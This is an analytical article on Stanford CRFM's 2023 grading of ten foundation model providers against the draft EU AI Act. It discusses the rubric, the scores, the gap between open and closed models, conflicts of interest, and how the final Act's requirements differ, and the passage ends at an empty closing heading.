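# Stanford CRFM's 2023 grading of foundation model providers against the draft EU AI Act

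## The draft law and the rubric built from it

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is a well-known example. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a draft of the EU's AI Act that placed legal duties on providers, the organisations that build such models and make them available. The next day, four researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which graded ten providers from 0 to 4 on each of twelve requirements in the draft and concluded that providers largely did not comply.

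The four were Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Daniel Zhang and Percy Liang. Liang directed the centre, and Bommasani was its "society lead" and a doctoral student in computer science. Zhang managed policy initiatives at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which includes the centre.

### What Parliament added

An EU law of this kind starts with a proposal from the European Commission. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the directly elected Parliament each adopt a position on it, and negotiators from all three institutions then agree on a common text in the trilogue. The Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and its first draft of the Act in April 2021, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). The Council settled its negotiating mandate in December 2022, according to National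 Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023). Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the Stanford group graded companies against that position. The institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act that entered into force on 1 August 2024 sets different duties and uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model".

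Much of the draft regulated AI by its use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. A foundation model fits badly into that scheme because it has no single use. Parliament therefore added separate duties for the model's provider. Zhang told reporters that Parliament's version of the Act was the only one so far to include such duties, according to Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023). The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) gives the reasoning in the preamble to the amendments. One foundation model can be built into countless other products, and the firms that make those products have no control over how the provider developed it. Parliament saw a power imbalance between these firms and the provider, and wanted responsibility to be shared fairly. It added that the new duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems.

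Most of the duties are in Article 28b and Section C of Annex VIII. Article 28b required providers, before putting a model on the market, to reduce foreseeable risks, use only properly governed datasets, reach "appropriate levels" of safety and performance, limit energy use, write documentation for downstream firms, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative AI also had to make clear to people that they were dealing with an AI, build safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Section C of Annex VIII listed the required contents of the database entry, including data sources, computing power, known risks and test results. The draft made no exception for open release, in which a provider publishes a model's weights so that others can run it themselves.

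Some of these are disclosure requirements, which oblige a provider to give information to others, while the rest are substantive requirements, which oblige it to do something else, such as make the model safer. Nearly all the difficulties with the study's headline finding result from this difference.

### From 22 requirements to twelve

The authors searched the draft for "foundation model" and related terms, then read all 349 pages in order to catch anything the search had missed. They came away with 22 requirements and dropped ten:

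- Five were too ill-defined to assess before the law applied: registration in the EU database, compliance before a model goes on the market, quality management, safeguards against illegal content, and the "appropriate levels" clause.
- Two were trivial, namely the provider's name and the model's name.
- One came too early. Providers had to keep technical documentation for ten years, and foundation models had not existed that long.
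- The other requirements already covered one more, a duty to follow general principles such as human oversight and fairness.
- The last, a duty to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, overlapped with the duty to disclose machine-generated content.

Each exclusion is reasonable on its own, since no company can, for example, register a model in a database that does not exist. But together they removed some of the heavier requirements and left lighter ones in place. The rubric omits the "appropriate levels" clause, which covered performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity over a model's whole life and was probably the most demanding sentence in Article 28b. It also omits the duty to prevent illegal content, but keeps the requirement to list the member states where a model is on sale. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote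 that the twelve requirements they kept leave out a few of the most substantive ones, which outsiders had no meaningful way to assess, and that the scores therefore understate how hard it would be to comply with all 22.

### The twelve rubrics

The draft stated its requirements in general terms and did not specify what would satisfy them. The Stanford researchers therefore used their own expertise to write a rubric for each requirement, setting out what earns each grade from 0 to 4. The table condenses their *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* and adds the main place in the draft where each requirement appears.

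| Area | Requirement | Place in the draft | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sources | Annex VIII C | One point each: a generic description; the training stages; the sizes of the sources; fine-grained sourcing |
| Data | Data governance | Art. 28b(2)(b) | 1: vague mention; 2–3: specific protocols on suitability or bias; 4: explicit rule that data must pass governance measures |
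| Data | Copyrighted data | Art. 28b(4)(c) | 1: vague acknowledgement; 2–3: discussion of specific material; 4: copyrighted data separated from the rest |
| Compute | Compute | Annex VIII C | One point each: model size; training time with number and type of chips; total training operations (FLOPs); wider context, such as who supplied the computing |
| Compute | Energy | Art. 28b(2)(d) | One point each: energy used; emissions; how the provider measured them; steps to reduce them |
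| Model | Capabilities and limitations | Annex VIII C | 1: vague; 2–3: some specifics; 4: fine-grained, with evaluations or examples |
| Model | Risks and mitigations | Art. 28b(2)(a), Annex VIII C | One point each: list of risks; list of mitigations; how well the mitigations work; why any remaining risks cannot be mitigated |
| Model | Evaluations | Art. 28b(2)(c), Annex VIII C | One point each: accuracy on several benchmarks; unintentional harms; intentional harms; other factors, such as robustness |
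| Model | Testing | Art. 28b(2)(c), Annex VIII C | 1–2: internal tests; plus one each for outside evaluation and outside adversarial testing |
| Deployment | Machine-generated content | Art. 28b(4)(a), recital 60g | 1–3: disclosure within the provider's own service; plus one for a mechanism that works beyond it, such as a watermark |
| Deployment | Member states | Annex VIII C | 2: names the states where it permits or prohibits use; 4: detailed practice in each state |
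| Deployment | Downstream documentation | Art. 28b(2)(e), recital 60g | 1: generic acknowledgement; 2: documents exist; 3–4: clear route to downstream firms |

Seven of the rubrics are additive, so a provider collects points for separate items in any combination. The other five describe levels, and the grader picks the one that fits best. Additive rules are easier for an outsider to check, since a company either published its model's size or did not. Levels need more judgement. For example, "some grounded discussion" of copyrighted material earns either 2 or 3 points, and the rubric does not define the difference.

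OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. GPT-4 therefore loses three of the four points on the compute rubric: one for model size, one for the number and type of chips together with the training time, and one for total operations. The fourth point is for wider context, and nothing in the report's statement of scope would earn it. Based on the report, GPT-4 gets 0 out of 4, or 1 if a grader found the computing supplier named elsewhere. This is consistent with Techzine's *Research*, a news article on the published scores, which lists computing power among GPT-4's weak points, along with copyright and energy.

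The same report is harder to score on the data sources rubric. OpenAI describes the training data as publicly available data, such as internet data, plus data licensed from third parties. That is close to the rubric's own example of a vague description, which earns one point. The report also says that OpenAI first pre-trained the model to predict text and then fine-tuned it with human feedback. Even under an additive rule, two careful graders could disagree about whether this counts as a description of the stages and earns a second point.

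### Scoring

Stanford CRFM graded each provider on one flagship model, which it chose to represent that provider. Greenberg's *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?* lists the ten: GPT-4 (OpenAI), PaLM 2 (Google), Claude (Anthropic), LLaMA (Meta), Command (Cohere), Jurassic-2 (AI21 Labs), Luminous (Aleph Alpha), BLOOM (BigScience, a research project that the study pairs with the company Hugging Face), GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) and Stable Diffusion v2 (Stability AI). Stable Diffusion v2 generates images, and the others work mainly with text.

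The two lead authors independently graded all ten providers on each of the twelve requirements, using only public information. All four authors then discussed the grades as a panel and merged them into one set of 120, with a maximum of 48 points per provider. The project's code repository, Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act*, held a written justification and its source for every grade. The authors invited providers to respond.

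To show how far the two graders agreed before the panel met, the authors report a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa corrects for luck. Two people who hand out mostly zeros will often match without reading anything, so raw agreement flatters them. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of grades on which the two agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

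To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each grader gives 0 in 40% of cases, 1 in 20%, 2 in 20%, 3 in 10% and 4 in 10%. Chance agreement is then 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.26. If the graders match on 97 of the 120 grades, leaving 23 disagreements for the panel to settle, $p_o$ is 0.81 and kappa is about 0.74.

The authors call a kappa of 0.74 "substantial" agreement, the conventional label for that range. Unweighted kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 1 as seriously as one between 0 and 4, while weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. The authors do not say in their post which they used. The larger limitation is that kappa measures only whether two people apply a rubric the same way. The two graders had helped write this rubric, and they could agree on every grade even if it misrepresented the law.

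At least one final grade also departs from the written rule. The member states rubric allows 0, 2 or 4 points, but Techzine and Greenberg both report that Luminous received a 1. One point out of 48 changes little, but it shows the graders using discretion that the rubric did not give them.

### What "comply" meant

The Parliament draft was not yet law in June 2023, so nobody could comply with it or break it. The study could only assess whether the companies' conduct at the time would have met the draft's duties. A company has little reason to publish something before a law requires it, so a low grade is weak evidence of what that company would or could do under a binding rule. The researchers expected that enough incentive, such as fines, would change what companies did. They also wrote that their reading of the draft "is not genuine statutory interpretation", though it might inform such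 an interpretation.

A second problem, which better incentives would not fix, is that for several requirements the rubric measures something other than the legal duty. Energy is the clearest example. Article 28b required providers to design their models to reduce energy use, with the help of applicable standards, but expressly suspended that obligation until the standards existed. It also required models to be capable of measuring and logging their consumption. Neither provision required providers to publish figures, and Section C of Annex VIII has no line for energy. The preamble mentions reporting on energy and emissions, but for AI systems in general, and it leaves the method to the Commission. The rubric, however, awards all four of its points for disclosure, so a provider that had a very efficient model but published nothing would score 0, while one with a wasteful model would score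 3 if it published its consumption, emissions and measurement method.

The risk requirement has a milder version of the same problem. The draft required a provider to demonstrate that it had identified, reduced and mitigated foreseeable risks, and the database entry had to describe those risks and measures. The rubric follows the entry closely, including the explanation of why some risks cannot be mitigated, but it doesn't assess whether the measures were effective. The third point comes closest, because a provider earns it by describing how well its mitigations work, but it relies on the provider's own description.

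Elsewhere the rubric asks for more than the draft did. Section C required a list of the member states where a model was available. A bare list seems to earn 2 points out of 4, and full marks require an account of practice in each state. Section C also required a description of the model's performance, including on public or industry benchmarks. A provider that reported only its accuracy on several benchmarks could argue that it had met this requirement, but it would get 1 out of 4. CRFM thought the wording lacked detail and urged lawmakers to specify which dimensions of performance providers must disclose, such as robustness and fairness. The recommendation is sensible, but it means that the rubric partly graded companies against the law CRFM wanted.

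The rubric fits the draft law much better where the law itself required publication. The copyright clause required a public and "sufficiently detailed" summary, so a provider that had published nothing had plainly not complied. The fit is nearly as good for compute, since Section C called for computing power, training time and other information on the model's size to be entered in a database that Parliament wanted open to the public.

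The total is harder to defend as a measure of compliance. A legal duty is normally either met or not met, and the draft set no passing score. The total also gives a list of member states the same weight as the whole subject of risk. Zhang told Tech Brew that the scorecard reflected one interpretation of a draft that lacked specifics on enforcement and evaluation metrics. The grades make most sense as a measure of how much each provider had disclosed on topics Parliament had chosen.

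## The scores and what providers did not disclose

The ten providers together earned 203 of a possible 480 points, or 42%. BLOOM scored highest, with 36 out of 48, and Luminous scored lowest, with 5. The Stanford group published the grades as a chart, which *Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023), a paper on detecting AI-written text, reprints in full. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) repeats nine of the totals, and The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act* gives the tenth, 29 for GPT-NeoX. The subtotals below add up the grades in each area.

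| Provider | Flagship model | Release | Data and compute (of 20) | Model (of 16) | Deployment (of 12) | Total (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience / Hugging Face | BLOOM | Open | 19 | 10 | 7 | 36 |
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX | Open | 19 | 5 | 5 | 29 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Closed | 5 | 11 | 11 | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Closed | 3 | 14 | 8 | 25 |
| Cohere | Command | Closed | 7 | 9 | 7 | 23 |
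| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion v2 | Open | 13 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Meta | LLaMA | Open | 14 | 5 | 2 | 21 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | Closed | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude | Closed | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | Closed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Providers with similar total scores can disclose very different information. Cohere's Command and Meta's LLaMA are two points apart, but Meta disclosed twice as much about data and compute and far less about deployment. A 0 means only that the graders found no qualifying public information, so Claude's 0 for evaluations is not evidence that Anthropic had never evaluated it.

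Bommasani, one of the two lead graders, had contributed to the project that built BLOOM, the model that ranked first. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023), a follow-up study from that October, discloses that he co-wrote the paper that guided BLOOM's data governance and was therefore also one of the BLOOM paper's more than 350 authors. The June post does not disclose this. It also thanks Irene Solaiman for feedback without mentioning that she worked at Hugging Face. The graders' ties were not only to BLOOM, since the October statement lists Liang as a co-founder of Together AI, which hosts open models, and as a consultant until May 2023 to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer.

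The BLOOM connection matters most for data governance, where BLOOM got full marks under a rubric that lets the grader choose the level. Even with a 0 there, BLOOM would have had 32 points and stayed ahead of GPT-NeoX. Klyman, the other lead grader, reported no ties to any private company and graded separately before the panel met. Bommasani and colleagues also published their reasons for every grade, so a sceptic could check each one. Publishing the reasons was a better safeguard than disclosing the connection would have been, but the post should have done both.

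### The four weakest areas

Bommasani and colleagues highlight four areas in which many providers scored only 0 or 1: copyrighted data, compute and energy, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing.

| Requirement | BLOOM | GPT-NeoX | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Command | Stable Diffusion v2 | LLaMA | Jurassic-2 | Claude | Luminous | All (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
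| Data governance | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Copyrighted data | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Compute | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Energy | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Capabilities and limitations | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Risks and mitigations | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
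| Testing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Machine-generated content | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| Member states | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Downstream documentation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The member states requirement had the second-lowest score, but Stanford CRFM left it off its list of areas where many providers scored poorly. kaitchup, a newsletter on language models, called the points for this requirement easy to get, and a provider could earn half of them by listing countries.

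Providers scored lowest on disclosing copyrighted data, earning 7 of 40 possible points between them. The draft called for a public summary of the copyrighted material in a model's training data, and eight of the ten providers got 0 even though a vague acknowledgement would have earned a point. Meta and Stability AI got full marks for describing their data sources but 0 for disclosing which of them were copyrighted. Only EleutherAI separated copyrighted from other data in enough detail to earn a 4. CRFM notes that developers collect much of their training data from the internet, that a sizable share of it is probably copyrighted, and that the legality of training on it was unclear. A detailed summary could therefore help someone sue the company that published it.

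Disclosure has improved since then, but large gaps remain. The final Act also requires a public summary of training data. In 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that none of the summaries it assessed mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

Providers had published either nearly everything or nearly nothing about compute. All four open models got 4, five of the six closed models got 0, and the sixth, Luminous, got 1. Energy scores split the same way, with the open models getting 3 or 4 and the closed ones 0 or 1. CRFM attributes part of the energy gap to disagreement over how to measure consumption, and calls the reporting unreliable despite the tools that researchers have built for it. Disagreement over measurement cannot explain why providers didn't disclose compute,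 since a company that has trained a model knows how large it is and how long the training took. Google and OpenAI each stated in their technical reports that they were withholding many such details.

The draft required providers to explain why they could not mitigate the risks that remained, and none of the ten did so. The highest grade for risks was therefore 3, which went to GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Because the rubric gives one point per item, both must have listed risks, listed mitigations and described how well the mitigations worked. Many of the other providers listed risks, but relatively few disclosed their mitigations and how effective these were. Klyman told Axios that the missing information on effectiveness was the study's most concerning finding, because without it "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are" (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023).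 The missing explanations may be a harder problem, because a company would have to publicly name the known dangers that it was releasing anyway.

For evaluation and testing, the draft required results on public or industry benchmarks and the results of relevant internal and external tests. Only GPT-4 got the full 4 points for evaluations. Providers rarely measured deliberate misuse, robustness or calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Scores for testing were lower, with a total of 10 points out of 40 and no full marks. Three of the four open models got 0, although anyone who downloads such a model can test it. One point was for evaluation by outsiders, and the *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* gives HELM, a benchmark that CRFM built, as its example.

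CRFM blames the lack of agreed standards for some of this, especially for models that work with more than language. Stable Diffusion v2, the only image generator in the group, got 0 for both evaluations and testing. kaitchup argued that most language models are trained on the public benchmarks, which makes their scores misleading, and that requiring providers to publish the scores would not fix this.

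### Open and closed releases

Stanford CRFM found a "clear dichotomy" between open and closed releases. Open models did well on data and compute, where EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points, and closed models did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12. CRFM attributes the first difference to the kind of organisation involved. Groups that publish a model's weights often value transparency in general, so they also describe how they built the model. Closed providers usually sell products that run on their models, and may regard their training data as a competitive advantage or, where the data is copyrighted, as a legal liability. They do better on deployment because they serve models through their own interfaces, so they can monitor and influence how people use them. Open providers largely lose that ability once people have downloaded the weights.

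The grades support the claim about data and compute much better than the claim about deployment. On data and compute the four open models average 16.3 points out of 20 and the six closed ones 2.7, and the lowest open score, 13, is well above the highest closed score, 7. Suppose someone had attached the label "open" to four of the ten models at random. The chance of picking exactly the top four would be

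$$\frac{1}{\binom{10}{4}} = \frac{1}{210},$$

or about 0.5%. On deployment the closed models average 6 points out of 12 and the open ones 4.5, and the two groups overlap. BLOOM ties with Command and beats Claude, Jurassic-2 and Luminous. Random labels would give the closed group a lead at least this large in 55 of the 210 possible splits, or about one in four. PaLM 2 also accounts for most of the lead, since without it the closed average falls to 5. In October, the Index by Bommasani and colleagues put open developers slightly ahead on downstream disclosure, using a broader set of questions.

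Even the strong result does not show that releasing a model openly makes a provider disclose more about it. CRFM chose these ten providers rather than sampling them at random, and it suggests that some organisations prefer openness both in releasing models and in disclosing information about them. BigScience and EleutherAI were research groups with no commercial model to protect, and they might have documented their data just as fully if they had kept the weights private. Meta and Stability AI are more informative cases because they are companies, and a commercial motive did not rule out detailed disclosure. They scored 14 and 13 points out of 20 and lost most of the rest over copyright. Open models also get some of their advantage automatically, because anyone with the weights can work out the model's size, which is worth a point for compute.

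### Was compliance feasible?

The Stanford researchers concluded that providers could already comply with the Act. Their main evidence is a hypothetical provider that gets the higher of OpenAI's and BigScience's grades on each requirement. It would score 42 out of 48, or 87.5%. BigScience's BLOOM has 36 of those points, and the other six come from requirements where OpenAI's GPT-4 got a higher grade, with one point each for capabilities, risks, evaluations and testing, and two for member states. Using the best grade from all ten providers raises the total to 45, because EleutherAI had full marks for copyright and Google had full marks for member states. No provider earned the last three points, which were one each for risks, testing and machine-generated content.

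At least one provider had already reached each of the grades that make up a score of 42. A single provider might still be unable to reach them all, since an open release gives up control over deployment and closed providers had reasons to withhold information about data and compute. The grades suggest, though, that an open release conflicts only slightly with the deployment requirements. BigScience needed six more points to reach 42, and four of them were for fuller reporting and testing, which an open release does not prevent. The other two, for member states, concern deployment, but a project that lets anyone download its model can still state where it permits use, even if it cannot easily control where people use it. OpenAI needed 17 more points, 16 of them for data and compute, so its main obstacle was its decision to keep that information secret.

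The Stanford researchers thought that enough transparency to satisfy the draft "should be commercially feasible" if industry standards or regulation moved all providers together. This is plausible, because a company that is alone in publishing its training details helps its rivals, but under a common rule it would see their details too. The researchers also saw no significant barrier to better reporting on limitations, risks and standard benchmarks, and considered much of the work minimal compared with building and providing a model. They thought many providers could score in the high 30s or 40s.

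EleutherAI, the second-highest scorer in the Stanford study, wrote in the summer of 2023 that it could not meet some of the draft's requirements. The study had just given it 4 out of 4 for energy, but EleutherAI did not own the GPUs it used to train its models, and the cloud companies that owned them treated some of the energy and environmental data as proprietary. EleutherAI also read the draft as applying separately to every saved version of a model. Its Pythia project, a set of models for studying how language models learn, had released more than 5,000 such versions, and each would have needed its own documentation and tests. The study graded only one flagship model per provider, so its scores could not reflect this extra work.

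As kaitchup pointed out, developers had built all the graded models before the draft appeared, so the scores do not measure how hard it would be to comply on purpose. BLOOM's developers might easily have earned more points if they had known the rules in advance, which makes the claim that compliance is feasible look stronger. However, the claim is weakened by the omission of several of the most demanding requirements from the twelve that were graded, since a provider scoring 42 would still be some way from compliance with the Act.

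Later evidence supports Stanford CRFM on documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, rated 39 models on 21 documentation criteria from the AI Act. Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI initiative designed with the Act in mind, scored 38 out of 42; the average was 26.9. A single provider can therefore meet most documentation criteria if it plans for them, but such a score is little evidence of how hard it is to make a model safer.

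### What the authors recommended

Most of the recommendations concern disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues urged EU policymakers to define the draft's vague terms, give enforcement agencies enough technical staff and resources, and consider stronger deployment duties for organisations that put models on the market. They also wanted providers to report how people use their models, for example for medical advice or legal documents. That duty could apply only to the most influential providers, just as the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on very large online platforms. They advised other governments to put transparency first, citing the harms that followed from opaque social media platforms, and asked legislators, regulators and courts to clarify how copyright applies to training and to what models generate. They said providers should copy the best performer among those with a similar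 release strategy and work with academics and civil society on industry standards. Anthropic and AI21 Labs got 0 for downstream documentation, so for them that would have meant starting with the kind of documents that Cohere and Google already supplied.

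## How the study was used and what the final law requires

On 22 June 2023, within a week of the study's release, Axios reported that it would feature in a House Science Committee hearing on AI innovation that day. According to Axios, the researchers were warning that leading models were "woefully non-compliant" with responsible AI standards. The grades could not support such a strong claim, because they measured providers against a draft that was not yet law.

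Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was one of five witnesses. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he argued that open systems "can be more compliant with AI regulation than their closed counterparts". He cited the Stanford study, in which BigScience was the only provider to score above 75%, while AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic scored below 25%.

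The grades support this cautious wording. The four open models averaged 27 points out of 48 and the six closed ones about 16. But Delangue compared the best open model with the three worst closed ones. PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Command all scored higher than the open models LLaMA and Stable Diffusion v2. He also left out deployment, where closed models did somewhat better. He wrote that EleutherAI scored highest on disclosure requirements, but that is true only of data and compute, where it tied with BLOOM.

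His company had an obvious interest in the result, since the study paired it with BLOOM, the top scorer. His written statement shows this connection by referring to "Hugging Face's BigScience", but his spoken statement does not. According to the official record of the hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he offered BLOOM as an example of "safer AI thanks to openness", on the grounds that Stanford had found it the model most compliant with the EU AI Act. The study had not measured safety, and it gave BLOOM only 2 out of 4 points each for risks and testing.

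### The compromise proposal of December 2023

The study's influence on the EU's own law is harder to establish. Stanford CRFM wrote in August 2024 that its researchers had "extensively engaged with EU legislators" in the months after the study, but it did not credit any clause of the Act to their work. The researchers set out their aims in a detailed proposal published in the last days of the negotiations.

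Talks on the AI Act had stalled over foundation models. According to Stanford CRFM, Parliament wanted binding requirements and the Commission had proposed two tiers of them. The Council was split. Spain, which held its presidency, favoured two tiers, while France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements. The French developer Mistral AI complained that compliance would be a burden, but an alliance of small and medium-sized European firms wanted requirements for foundation models.

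The Stanford proposal adopted the two tiers. Every commercial or well-resourced provider would register its models in a public EU database and publish a transparency report on each one. Most of the report's contents came from the Parliament draft, with changes that addressed problems the June grading had exposed:

- A provider that did not know its energy use and emissions could instead name the operator and location of the hardware, so that others could estimate them. This would have eased EleutherAI's problem with its cloud suppliers.
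- Providers would explain why remaining risks "are not mitigated", where the draft had said "cannot be mitigated". None of the ten providers had given the explanation that the draft called for.
- Providers would report results on public benchmarks and on industry ones. The draft had let them choose.
- The summary of training data would no longer single out copyrighted material, the topic on which providers had scored worst.

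The authors also estimated what each item in the report would cost a provider. They rated 13 of the 16 items "minimal cost" and the other three (data sources, the data summary, and risks and mitigations) "some cost". They conceded that these estimates might be wrong. The estimates also leave out the cost of lawyers, which matters most for data sources because the authors expected that item to need legal review.

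The upper tier was for models with a demonstrated impact on society, which regulators might measure by the number of paying customers, downstream applications or users. The proposal left the threshold to the AI Office, the Commission body that now enforces the rules for these models. Providers in this tier would have to secure their models against theft, test them adversarially, give approved independent auditors access, and report harmful incidents through a central platform also open to users and other outsiders. The researchers presented the proposal as possible common ground for the negotiators and stressed that it was not their view of an ideal law.

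The final Act resembles Stanford's proposal in several respects. Both have two tiers, but the Commission and Spain had proposed tiers before Stanford endorsed them. The closest match is the training data summary. Stanford CRFM says the two texts "match exactly" in dropping the specific reference to copyright, but it does not say in its analysis that the negotiators took the idea from Stanford.

The negotiators chose differently on several points that the researchers had stressed. The Act's default test for the upper tier is the computing power used in training, with measures of market reach only as alternatives. It does not give independent auditors access to models or let outsiders report harm as the December proposal would have, and it keeps most of the required information from the public. The researchers clearly took part in the debate, but in their own account they do not trace any clause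 of the law to the June study or the December proposal.

### What happened to the twelve requirements

The final Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk" from other general-purpose models. It presumes systemic risk when a provider has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a threshold the European Commission is reviewing, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. By one set of estimates, eight models exceeded the threshold in August 2024, including only one of the ten graded models, GPT-4.

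*Article 53* of the AI Act (European Commission) sets out the duties for all providers. *Annex XI* lists what a provider must document for the authorities, and *Annex XII* lists what it must give to downstream firms (both at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The table compares these provisions with the twelve requirements Stanford graded.

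| Requirement graded in 2023 | In the final Act | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Kept: origin of the data and how the provider obtained and selected it | Authorities on request; downstream firms in less detail; the public through a summary |
| Data governance | Changed: the provider describes its checks for unsuitable or biased data, with no explicit duty to use only governed datasets | Authorities on request |
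| Copyrighted data | Changed: a summary of all training content, plus a policy for complying with copyright law | The public (summary only) |
| Compute | Kept: operations, training time and number of parameters | Authorities on request; downstream firms get the number of parameters |
| Energy | Changed: known or estimated consumption, with no duty to reduce it | Authorities on request |
| Capabilities and limitations | Kept | Downstream firms |
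| Risks and mitigations | Systemic-risk models only: the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks | Nobody automatically; the AI Office can ask |
| Evaluations | Results kept for all models; detailed methods for systemic-risk models only | Authorities on request |
| Testing | A description of the testing process for all models; adversarial testing for systemic-risk models only | Authorities on request |
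| Machine-generated content | Changed: now a duty on AI systems, under Article 50 | Users; machine-readable marks for detection |
| Member states | Dropped | Nobody |
| Downstream documentation | Kept | Downstream firms |

Of the study's twelve requirements, only the list of member states is entirely absent from the final law. The larger change is that less of the information must be made public. Seven of the requirements came at least partly from what Parliament wanted listed in a public database. Of those seven, only the one on data sources still requires any public disclosure.

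Stanford CRFM reached the same conclusion more systematically. Bommasani, Klyman, Liang and a new co-author, Alice Hau, coded each requirement for general-purpose AI in the final Act by whether it called for disclosure or action, which providers it covered, and who received any information. They counted 25 requirements, most of them disclosures to governments or downstream firms, often of the same information to both. The only public disclosure specific to general-purpose AI was the summary of training data. Models without systemic risk had one substantive requirement, the copyright policy.

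Free and open-source models without systemic risk have still fewer duties. Their providers do not have to write the documentation for authorities or downstream firms, which leaves mainly the public summary and the copyright policy. In 2023 open models had scored best on data and compute, so the final Act requires least on these topics from the kind of provider that had disclosed most. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Stanford CRFM noted that many models with open weights have licences that do not meet the usual open-source definition.

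How the Act covers energy use remains unsettled. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) argued that the Act had left out the energy models use to answer requests, and proposed an interpretation that would include it. In 2026 the Commission was still consulting on how to measure energy consumption and considering an energy and emissions label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

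### Why public information is no longer enough

Grading from public documents made some sense for the draft, which would have put much of the information in a public database, but it doesn't work for the final Act. A company that publishes nothing about its training compute would get 0 out of 4 on the June rubric. Under the final Act, it can comply in full by keeping the figures on file and giving them to the AI Office when asked, and the authorities must then keep them confidential. A provider with a high score for disclosure could still fail to comply, because it might have no copyright policy or have done little about systemic risks.

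Anyone can still read a training data summary, or use a chatbot to check whether it identifies itself as an AI. Business customers can judge the documentation they receive. But only the authorities can see compute, energy use, data governance and most test results, unless a provider publishes them.

Stanford CRFM objected that it is much less obvious how the disclosures will lead to greater accountability when so few people see them. But confidential disclosure can reasonably be defended because it is less likely to help a company's competitors or expose it to lawsuits, so a regulator can demand more detail than the company would willingly publish. The regulator can also test the model itself. Confidential disclosure only works if the regulator has the staff to check what it receives.

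Klyman and Bommasani, two of the June authors, later ran into the same difficulty in the United States. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and information the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

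Their method improved on the June rubric by quoting the commitments directly in each indicator, which left graders less room to add requirements of their own. But the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The average score for protecting model weights against theft was 17%, and 11 companies got 0%. Some of them may well have had good security that they preferred not to describe. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and recommended that future commitments require companies to show publicly how they have met them.

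Two other evaluations, COMPL-AI (2024) and Aithos's LARA (2026), test how models behave, so their results do not depend on what a company publishes. These tests can find unsafe or biased answers, but they cannot show whether a provider has written the documentation that the Act requires.

### The law in force

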